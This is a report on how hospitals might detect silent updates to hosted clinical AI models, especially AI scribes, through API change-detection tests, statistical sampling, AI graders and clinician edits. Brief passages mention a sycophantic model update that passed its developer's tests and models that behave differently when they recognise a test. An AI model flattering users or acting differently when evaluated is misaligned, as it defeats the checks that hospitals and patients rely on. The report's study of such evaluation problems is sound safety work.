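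An AI committee would want roughly this for every update. But AEGIS evaluates a new iteration before clinicians use it, and can do so because the records show which patients had sepsis. When a developer points an alias to a new version of a model, the hospital has no chance to hold that version back.

The University of Wisconsin's health system has published a rare tally of its committee's decisions. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that, as of 2022, there had been ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The applications included tools for severe sepsis, falls and emergency department crowding. Tools older than the committee went through a shorter review.

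The Wisconsin team uses "retirement" only for tools that the hospital no longer needs, not for tools removed because of errors or poor performance. The tally therefore includes no tool that the committee withdrew for working badly. With only nine applications, all of them could easily have worked well. The committee's checks could also have been poor at finding faults, and the tally is not enough to tell which.

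Even teams that build their own tools can be slow to start checking them. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that was set up in 2019 to develop and deploy algorithms. Its monitoring "began in earnest" in spring 2024, and it then wrote a separate monitoring plan for each algorithm. Unlike this group, a hospital that buys a hosted product usually doesn't know when the software changes.

### The Epic sepsis model

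The best-known local test of a vendor's claims also took place at Michigan Medicine. Epic's patient record system, the leading one in American hospitals, includes a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019.

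A standard measure of a sepsis model is how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would be right half the time. Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83% for its model, but at Michigan the figure was 63%.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It still flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that a hospital has to tune the model before using it, which is a fair point about the threshold. But changing the threshold reduces missed cases only by adding false alarms, or the reverse, because it does not make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

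Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time the study appeared. Any of them with enough patients and a capable analyst could have run the same test by comparing the model's numerical scores with the outcomes in patient records. The researchers could also treat ten months of scores as coming from a single model. A committee testing an AI scribe has no recorded outcome to compare with the scribe's output, and it cannot assume the product will stay the same.

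Michigan's committee also switched off the sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). It could act because false alarms are hard to ignore. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model itself had not changed, so a notice from the vendor would not have helped.

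Epic released a revised model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. A hospital that follows this advice takes part in the update and can compare the new model with the old one on the same patients. Hospitals can rarely do either when a vendor updates a hosted model.

### How many hospitals test their tools

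Researchers have repeatedly used American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys to find out how many hospitals test AI tools on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota analysed the 2023 survey, in which 2,425 hospitals answered the questions on predictive models. About 65% used such models, and of those, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. This means about 40% of the hospitals that answered both used predictive models and had tested their accuracy locally.

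In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed the 2024 survey, which covered 2,174 hospitals. Among hospitals with predictive models, 66% had tested most or all of them for accuracy and 53% had done so for bias, while 53% monitored most or all of them after launch. They also examined whether hospitals that tested more were more likely to adopt generative AI.

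| Checks that the hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models | Share of hospitals with such models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

Hospitals that made all three checks were less likely to be using generative AI than hospitals that made only one or two. Those making all three may have been more cautious, or their record systems may not have offered it yet. Hospitals that made none of the checks were even less likely to be using it, but there were many of them. The figures imply that almost a quarter of the hospitals using both kinds of AI did not routinely test or monitor their predictive models, which are easier to check than generative ones.

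Generative AI spread quickly after that. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that, of 2,203 hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. About a third of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries for patients, and a similar share used it to summarise records for handovers between nurses.

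Use of generative AI built into the patient record system nearly doubled in a year, from 32% to 61%. The study compares the 77% with the earlier 32%, but the 77% isn't limited to AI built into the record system.

Richwine and colleagues report who uses these tools but not who tests them. The 2023 and 2024 testing figures cover only predictive models. Hospitals probably check their AI scribes less closely than those models, because notes are harder to check than predictions.

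The answers are also self-reported. The AHA asks the person who knows most about the hospital's IT to respond, and only about half of hospitals do. A hospital that checked a model once, three years ago, could truthfully say that it had evaluated it. The survey's question about monitoring after launch is more useful, but a hospital could answer "yes" whether it looks at a dashboard once a year or runs an automated check every day.

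In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive models said that a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating the models, and 74% named more than one responsible party. Sharing the work can bring in more expertise, but each group may also assume that another has read the vendor's latest notice.

### Small hospitals

The large academic centres that publish their charters are not typical of hospitals. Michigan's charter names about 40 members, including non-voting members. A critical access hospital, the official category for small and mostly remote American hospitals, has at most 25 beds.

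Hospitals with more resources are more likely to test their models. In the 2024 survey, 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For monitoring after launch, the figures were 62% and 38%. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in the 2023 data, local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

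After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were about eight percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but found no clear difference for generative AI. A small hospital can start using an AI scribe without the carefully structured data that many predictive models need, and without anyone who has ever tested an AI tool. In 2025, 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, so they may have had no earlier experience of evaluating models.

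Diaz (2026), in *Mayo AI chief*, reports that even at Mayo Clinic, a rich and well-known American hospital group, the chief AI officer considers the cost of maintaining clinical AI tools far higher than expected. A small hospital could save money by relying on a larger one's tests of the same product, but only if the larger hospital published its results before the product changed again. This would work best for faults that affect every hospital, such as a bad model update, and less well for faults that depend on local accents, note templates or the mix of patients.

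### Accreditation and vendors' duties

The Joint Commission began requiring drug committees in 1965. In 2025 it published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* summarises the guidance's main recommendations as governance teams from several disciplines, oversight in proportion to risk, data protection, openness with patients and continuous monitoring.

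Continuous monitoring is the most important part for a hosted model, and it goes further than Michigan's charter. Richwine and colleagues suggest that AI scribes spread so fast partly because hospitals see them as lower-risk than other uses of AI. If so, a hospital that monitors higher-risk tools more closely could give the most widely used generative tool some of the least scrutiny. A committee could reasonably rank a scribe below a tool that recommends doses, but it should also consider how many notes the scribe writes and how often the product changes.

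URAC, another American accreditor, runs a programme specifically for AI. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), written from the viewpoint of an organisation that went through the programme, calls it healthcare's first AI accreditation. However, accreditation assesses the organisation, so a hospital could keep its certificate even if a developer replaced the model behind its AI scribe.

Hospital staff have also begun to ask more of vendors. In October 2026, in *‘AI is a living organism’*, Dyrda (2026) spoke with the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health, in Illinois, and Johns Hopkins' community physician group about what vendors owe health systems once a tool is in use. Two weeks later, the American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, published an issue brief that gives physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities,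 according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The brief does not bind developers, so a hospital that wants notice of updates still has to get that requirement into a contract.

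## Can a committee detect a changed model by testing it?

A committee may test a hosted model to learn whether it has changed and whether it has become worse for the hospital's patients. Researchers have developed checks for change that can run hourly for less than a dollar a year, at least for anyone with direct access to the model. Checking for harm is still expensive because someone has to judge the answers, and measuring rare errors takes thousands of judgements.

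### Checking whether the model has changed

The cheapest method is log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues used to watch 189 endpoints. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text, and the method compares those numbers over time:

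1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request, because the numbers vary slightly between identical requests. The team's experiments used ten repeats.
3. Average each token's log probability over the repeats.
4. Do the same at a later date, and calculate how far the averages have moved, ignoring direction.
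5. Shuffle the responses between the two dates many times and recalculate the movement each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a movement larger than the real one, the model has probably changed.

To measure sensitivity, the team made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method rated the altered one as more suspicious about 92% of the time. It could detect a single step of extra training on one example. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. Asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year and do slightly worse, at 88%.

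The method examines only the first token, so it could miss an update that shortens answers without changing how they begin. None of the methods the team tried could easily detect a light form of retraining that barely changes the weights. The method also requires log probabilities, which most endpoints do not return. Where it worked, the results suggested that some closed models are quite stable. The team found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of tracking, although Azure's GPT-4o changed once between June and December 2025.

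*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the reply. The team sets the temperature to zero, so the model should always pick its most likely token. For some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny differences in the servers' arithmetic make the reply switch between them. The team finds these prompts by trying many short ones three times each. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so a reply that used to vary becomes constant.

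Hourly checks with this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In a live trial on 53 endpoints, the team found eight lasting changes in 23 days. In one of them, requests for a Mistral model had begun going to an entirely different model, which the hosting company Together AI confirmed in its public changelog. But the method works best at a temperature of zero, and GPT-6 Astra does not let customers set the temperature.

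*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares longer answers. The method collects several answers to each prompt from two sources, such as the same service in January and in June, and counts the positions where the text matches. If answers from the same month match each other more closely than answers from different months, the model has probably changed. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as running the model at lower numerical precision. In audits of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, which cost less than a dollar each, 11 endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had released.

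Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify that the provider is serving the right model.

Two other methods require the tester to run a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the tester takes one answer per prompt from the service and many from the trusted copy, then ranks them all by how predictable their wording is. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers cluster at one end over many prompts, the models differ.

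*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The method counts the answers that are very improbable under the tester's own copy of the expected model, after adjusting for harmless differences in settings. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary endpoints tested. In 13 of 16 test cases, 200 requests gave the method at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that sent one request in ten to another model. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method almost never detected it.

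| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost | Can it track a closed model over time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | Direct access, with log probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Yes, if the service returns them |
| Prompts with tied replies | Direct access, ideally at a temperature of zero | $2.20 a year, hourly | Yes, if the service allows the setting |
| Model equality testing | Direct access, with repeated answers to the same prompts | Under $1 per audit | Yes, with earlier answers as the reference |
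| Rank-based uniformity test | Direct access and a trusted copy of the model | One paid request per prompt, plus local computing | No |
| API-TAIL | Direct access and a trusted copy of the model | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes of local computing | No |

Making these methods tolerate harmless variation also makes them less sensitive. When Mei and colleagues adjusted model equality testing and the rank-based test to ignore legitimate differences in settings, neither could detect a one-in-ten substitution with 200 requests. A hospital that wanted to know about every change would get many alerts about new chips and settings, but if it filtered those out, it could miss a real substitution.

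### What a hospital can test through a vendor's product

A hospital that uses an AI scribe usually has no direct access to the model, so staff cannot send it the letter "x", set its temperature or ask for log probabilities. Even if the vendor named the model, the hospital could not get a trusted copy for comparison if the model were closed.

The hospital could open its own account with the same cloud host and track the same model there. That would reveal some changes to the weights and serving software, but not changes to the vendor's prompt. The hospital's copy might also run a different version from the vendor's if their upgrade settings differed.

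Model equality testing is the easiest to adapt because it needs only text. Staff could play the same recorded consultations to the scribe each month and compare the notes. But playing 25 ten-minute recordings ten times each would mean about 42 hours of audio per round. Gao and colleagues mostly tested passages of up to 50 tokens, and a clinical note is much longer. Small differences in speech recognition would also add variation to the notes.

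The vendor is better placed to run the cheap checks because it already sends requests directly to the model. If it ran them hourly and shared the results, the committee could run its expensive tests only when something had changed. At the rates Chauvin and colleagues measured, the committee might need two to seven rounds of testing in three years instead of 156 weekly ones, plus a round for each of the vendor's own important releases.

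The committee cannot use any of these methods to determine whether a change is harmful. An update that drops allergies from the notes could set off the same alert as one that affects no patients.

### How many notes a test needs

The committee has to judge the notes to find out whether they have become worse. Suppose it sets a standard for acceptable notes, and 95% of notes meet it. It wants to detect an update that lowers that to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the statistical power).

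If the committee draws fresh cases before and after the update, the standard approximation for the number of cases in each round is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the part in square brackets is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so the formula gives 432. A slightly more exact version gives 435.

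Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a small change takes a very large number of cases. When a rare error doubles, the formula gives roughly 23.5 divided by the original error rate, so an error that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as many cases to detect.

| Change to detect | Fresh cases in each round | Same cases in both rounds, at best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable notes fall from 95% to 90% | About 435 | About 155 |
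| Errors rise from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 | About 780 |
| Errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 | About 7,800 |

The bottom row matters most for patient safety. A hospital that produces 2,000 scribe notes a day would have to review almost 12 days' worth from before the update and the same number from after it to detect that rise with fresh cases.

The top row may understate how many notes are needed to test scribes. 31% of notes had at least one failure under the strict rule that Fox and colleagues used. Detecting a rise from 31% to 36% would take about 1,400 notes per round, because results vary more when failures are common.

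Even if the committee checks 300 notes and finds no serious errors, it cannot confidently rule out a serious error rate of 1%, which at this hospital would mean 20 seriously wrong notes a day. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 notes would still have about a 5% chance of containing no serious errors (0.99³⁰⁰).

### Running the same cases before and after

The committee needs fewer cases if it reruns a fixed test set after an update, because a fresh set might contain harder consultations than the first. Reusing the same cases removes that source of chance, and only the notes that changed from acceptable to unacceptable, or the reverse, count as evidence.

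The figures in the last column of the table apply to an update that makes some notes worse and improves none. In each row, the committee needs enough cases to expect about eight new failures. In practice, some notes improve while others get worse, which makes an overall decline harder to detect. If 6% of notes went from acceptable to unacceptable and 1% went the other way, detecting the fall from 95% to 90% would take about 220 cases.

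Results from real models are close to that. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on shared test questions. Using the same questions for both models typically halved the variance of the difference between their scores, which also halves the number of cases needed. Two versions of one model may resemble each other more than Wang's pairs did, in which case the reduction would be larger.

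Wang also found that much of the remaining noise arises because models answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. On a set of 164 programming questions, the smallest difference that a test could reliably distinguish from chance was 11 percentage points when the models got separate questions and answered each one once. It fell to 8 points when they got the same questions, and to between 2 and 4 points with averaging as well.

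Averaging scores over several notes from each consultation reduces the number of recordings a hospital needs more than it reduces the work of judging the notes. If the scribe drafts five notes from each of 100 consultations, someone still has to judge 500 notes.

### False alarms

A committee would probably track several things at once, such as missing allergies, invented examinations, wrong doses and failures in particular clinics. Suppose it tests 20 measures every week at the 5% significance level. Even if the scribe never changes, the committee should expect an average of one false alarm a week, or 52 a year. If the measures are independent, almost two-thirds of weeks will have at least one. Staff who investigate that many false alarms are likely to take a real one less seriously.

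The committee can require stronger evidence for each measure. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 lowers the expected number of false alarms to fewer than three a year. But detecting the fall from 95% to 90% with fresh cases would then take about 830 notes per round instead of 435.

Rechecking the data as each result arrives makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common industry practice of repeating a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a rolling window after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The 5% rate holds only for a single planned test, not for hundreds of tests where the tester can stop at the first bad result.

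Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and, for each new result, bets a little of it that quality has fallen. If quality has not fallen, the stake has no tendency to grow, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often someone checks. The method still needs data. In one of Li's simulations, a monitor that fully graded every item took a median of 327 steps to detect a fall in quality.

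Li also found that a single overall score can hide a local problem. When a mild decline affected only one topic, a monitor of the pooled score never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately did. A hospital would have the same problem if an update made the scribe worse only in cardiology. Tracking each clinic separately would help, but it would mean more measures, with fewer cases for each.

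### Stable averages and changed answers

A steady overall score can hide new errors, as with GPT-4's readings of heart patients' telephone calls. Suppose a hospital has 400 test cases and the scribe handles 380 of them acceptably. After an update, it handles 12 of the cases it used to fail but fails 12 that it used to handle. The score is still 95%, and a statistical test shows no change in accuracy because the gains and losses cancel. But if the 12 fixed cases involved clumsy wording and the 12 new failures left out drug allergies, the update has made the scribe more dangerous.

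Real updates often improve some answers and worsen others. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), an early study of updates to hosted models, found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, at least one previously correct answer almost always became wrong. One update raised accuracy on a set of online comments by 7.7% but made 1.8% of the previously correct answers wrong.

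Some of these flips could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Llama the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%, but 11.0% of the questions showed a reliable improvement and 10.3% a reliable decline. The newer Llama improved in law, economics and psychology but did worse in physics. In a second pair of models, from the Qwen family, the newer version did worse in law, although chance could explain the total number of declines in that pair.

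Asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli calculates that three answers per question would be enough for high reliability. The models were small and the questions were multiple-choice, so the exact rates may not apply to the models behind current scribes.

If a hospital could predict which answers an update would make worse, it could review only those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would predict this in six pairs of open-weight models. The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple maths. On harder maths and programming, combining it with a comparison of the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to the same answer often worked better. No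 signal worked everywhere, and all of them came from inside the models, which a hospital usually cannot see.

Some changes do not affect an accuracy score. In two scenarios in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, a chatbot changed its answer but still did not give the choice that best matched the guidelines. A right-or-wrong score would be the same before and after the change, though a patient might have received different treatment. The average in the Levothyrox trial may have hidden individual differences in the same way.

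The committee should therefore read the cases that changed, not only compare the scores. With a fixed test set, staff can read the old and new notes for the same consultation side by side. Once someone has found the new failures, a clinician can read all twelve in an afternoon.

### Who judges the notes

Finding those failures takes the most time. If a clinician takes ten minutes to check a note against its recording, 435 notes take about 72 hours, four times the 18 hours that Michigan Medicine's AI committee meets in a year. At the same speed, 2,300 notes take more than 380 hours and 23,500 take about 3,900, or roughly two years of full-time work.

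Clinicians may also change their standards between rounds, and Fox and colleagues' reassessment showed that this can alter the failure rate as much as any update. A committee can limit this problem by giving the same reviewers the old and new notes together, in random order and without dates, but it then has to pay for a second review of the old notes.

AI graders are much cheaper than clinicians. In Li's study, a call to the stronger of two graders cost about a sixth of a cent, so 435 calls would cost less than a dollar. Grading a consultation transcript would cost more because it is longer than Li's items, but still far less than a clinician's time.

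But an AI grader is often a hosted model too, and its developer can change it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark the same practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a model, the average mark changed by more than chance could explain, and the largest change was 133 points. If a hospital's grader became that much stricter, the hospital could conclude that its scribe had got worse when the scribe had not changed.

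An updated grader can also lose the ability to distinguish good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a reviewer of proposals, it gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top selections changed. A hospital using such a grader might see steady scores while its notes got worse.

A newer grader isn't necessarily a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another, and found a robust improvement only from the smallest model to the next size up.

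The usual safeguard is an *anchor set*, a small collection of items that people have already graded. The hospital regularly has the AI grader mark these items again. Since neither the items nor the human grades change, any lasting shift in the AI's grades must come from the grader. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the fifth and smallest would have needed about 100. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, an anchor set detected the switch in all 60 runs.

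The safeguard can mislead if the scribe and the grader use the same model, because an update could change both at once. Li's rule is to attribute the problem to the grader when both alarms go off close together, because a changed grader's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product. The hospital might then recalibrate the grader and overlook the change in the scribe. It could avoid this by running an open-weight grader on its own computers, where nobody else can update it, but it would need staff who can maintain the grader.

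When errors are rare, even a stable AI grader needs clinicians to check the notes it flags. Suppose it catches every harmful error but also wrongly flags 2% of sound notes. If 0.1% of 23,500 notes contain a harmful error, it would flag about 24 notes with real errors and 470 sound ones. A clinician could check those in about 82 hours, compared with 3,900 hours to check every note. But no real grader catches every error, and a clinician who checked only the flagged notes would never see the ones it missed.

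### Faults that nobody thought to test for

A fixed test set can measure only what its authors thought to include, which is how the sycophantic GPT-4o update got past OpenAI's tests.

A hospital's tests are likely to have similar gaps, because people seldom write down what a product already does well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. When they left some of the requirements out of the prompt, models often met them anyway, with near-perfect results in 41% of cases.

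After an update, models were less likely to keep meeting requirements that the prompt did not state. Performance on these unstated requirements fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May snapshot to write skimmable text. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew.

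An AI scribe might list the symptoms a patient denied having even though the vendor's prompt doesn't ask for them. If the hospital's test set doesn't check for them either, an update could make the scribe stop listing them without changing the test results. The committee could ask clinicians from each specialty what they take for granted in a good note and add these to the test set, but it would then have more measures to grade and more false alarms to investigate.

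Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results on stored cases may not carry over to the clinic.

When staff discover a new kind of fault, they can add a case to the test set that would expose it, so they can catch it in later rounds if it returns. But the first time the fault occurs, someone will probably have to notice it in a real patient's note.

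## Can reports from daily use reveal a change that tests miss?

Daily use of an AI scribe can expose faults that a fixed test set doesn't cover. Doctors complain about odd notes and edit the drafts, reviewers can check a sample of real notes, and patients' later care may reveal mistakes. This evidence can take anywhere from hours to years to arrive.

### How often clinicians catch AI errors

A bizarre fault can produce complaints the same day. At the cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Any doctor would notice those errors. The clinic also caught a line advising a heart patient to continue chemotherapy, which the scribe had added after the patient talked about their cancer treatment. That advice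 sounds medically plausible, so a tired doctor could easily sign the note without noticing the error.

Human checking removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also notes that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Hospitals buy scribes to save time, but at that rate a doctor with 20 appointments a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

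People get worse at checking a tool's output once they trust it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. An update to a scribe could put doctors in a similar position, because they would see the new errors after months of good notes from the old version.

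In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The AI answers raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases. Physicians kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an update could make a tool more dangerous just by making its wrong answers look better sourced. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice also lowered diagnostic accuracy below the unaided level.

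These experiments tested advice about images and clinical questions. A doctor checking a scribe's note was present at the conversation and can compare the note with what they remember, so doctors may catch a larger share of the errors, at least in notes they read the same day.

### From a noticed error to a report

A doctor who spots a wrong dose in an AI-written draft will usually correct it without reporting it, so the committee doesn't hear about the error. If the doctor misses it, nobody can report it until a pharmacist, a colleague or the patient finds it, and that person may assume the doctor made it.

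Even willing doctors report less than they are asked to. At UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe and agreed to rate some of its drafts, with a target of 20 each. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that the physicians rated 356 drafts, 57% of the 620 requested, even though the form took a median of 38 seconds and they received regular reminders. Doctors who hadn't volunteered would probably rate a smaller share.

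ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people in 2026, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one per cent had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey counted people rather than outputs, so it can't provide an error rate. ECRI says healthcare has no central system for tracking that rate.

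There is also no good figure for the share of AI errors that staff report. Levine's figure for drugs was at most 10%, and the share for AI scribes could plausibly be similar. If half of serious errors are noticed, staff link half of those to the scribe, and they report 40% of the ones they link, then one serious error in ten is reported. These three numbers are invented, but none seems especially pessimistic.

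### What doctors' edits show

Doctors' edits are the fastest routine signal because they can be measured for every note. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. A hospital with 2,000 notes a week could detect a change of roughly three percentage points in the share of untouched notes from one week to the next. An update that made the notes wordier or rearranged their headings would probably show up that quickly.

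A change in how much doctors edit drafts is hard to interpret. If doctors edit less, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading closely. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both untouched and heavily edited notes, partly to watch for changes in doctors' vigilance. An update that made the model leave out symptoms a patient denied having could even lower the edit rate, because doctors would have less text to correct.

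Physicians also differ widely in how much they edit. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, so a committee should compare each physician's edits with that physician's own past edits. Otherwise, if a few heavy editors start using the model, the committee could mistake the rise in edits for a change in the model.

A count of edits doesn't show which edits matter. Changing "left" to "right" edits one word but may matter more than rewriting a paragraph for style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* notes that little research has compared real drafts with the finished notes to see what doctors changed. In live pilots among the 35 studies of drafted replies to patients in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them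 before sending. The share of edited replies can hardly rise further, so a hospital looking for a change in the model would have to measure how much clinicians changed each reply.

The hospital may not have the data anyway. At Davis the vendor calculated the edit figures, and because of technical problems it could supply figures for individual notes in only 960 of 7,545 cases.

### Checking real notes

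A committee can also have reviewers check a sample of real notes, which works for errors common enough to appear in a few hundred of them. The Davis physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes they rated and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If an update doubled that 5.3% rate, checking another 356 notes would have about a 75% chance of detecting the rise. The physicians had three weeks to rate their notes, so a committee would take weeks to learn of the change.

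Software can do some checks without a reviewer by comparing a note with the rest of the patient record. If the scribe started recording planned ECGs as completed, software could count the notes that mention an ECG for which no tracing exists. It could also count telephone consultations whose notes describe a physical examination. A hospital could run such checks every night and see a large rise within days, but someone has to think of each check first.

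AI reviewers could read every note, but they are bad at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of AI reviewer on pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. The reviewers gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would score 50%. Results improved when the AI listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more cautious version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound ones.

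An AI reviewer that misses three-quarters of omissions is nearly useless for protecting an individual patient, but it might still detect a change. Suppose an update doubles the share of notes with an omission from 15% to 30%. If the same detection rates applied, the reviewer would flag about 185 of the week's 2,000 notes instead of 120, a difference too large to put down to chance. Those rates may not apply, because the thresholds set on the planted errors did not carry over to notes from real products. A hospital would have to calibrate the reviewer on its own notes and keep checking that the reviewer itself had not changed.

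AI can also point human reviewers to likely omissions. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians found more omissions in AI summaries when software flagged possible ones, but all three were co-authors of the paper.

### Patient outcomes

The committee ultimately cares about patient outcomes, but they are the slowest and noisiest evidence. Suppose 8,000 patients have AI notes over four weeks, and about 800 of them would be admitted to hospital in the following month anyway. Chance could easily move that number by 50 in either direction. If an update caused two more serious errors that each put a patient in hospital, nobody could detect them from the total.

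Researchers seldom measure patient outcomes, even for AI products that a regulator has reviewed. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Outcome data could reveal a large, lasting harm, but only after months or years.

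### One hospital compared with two hundred

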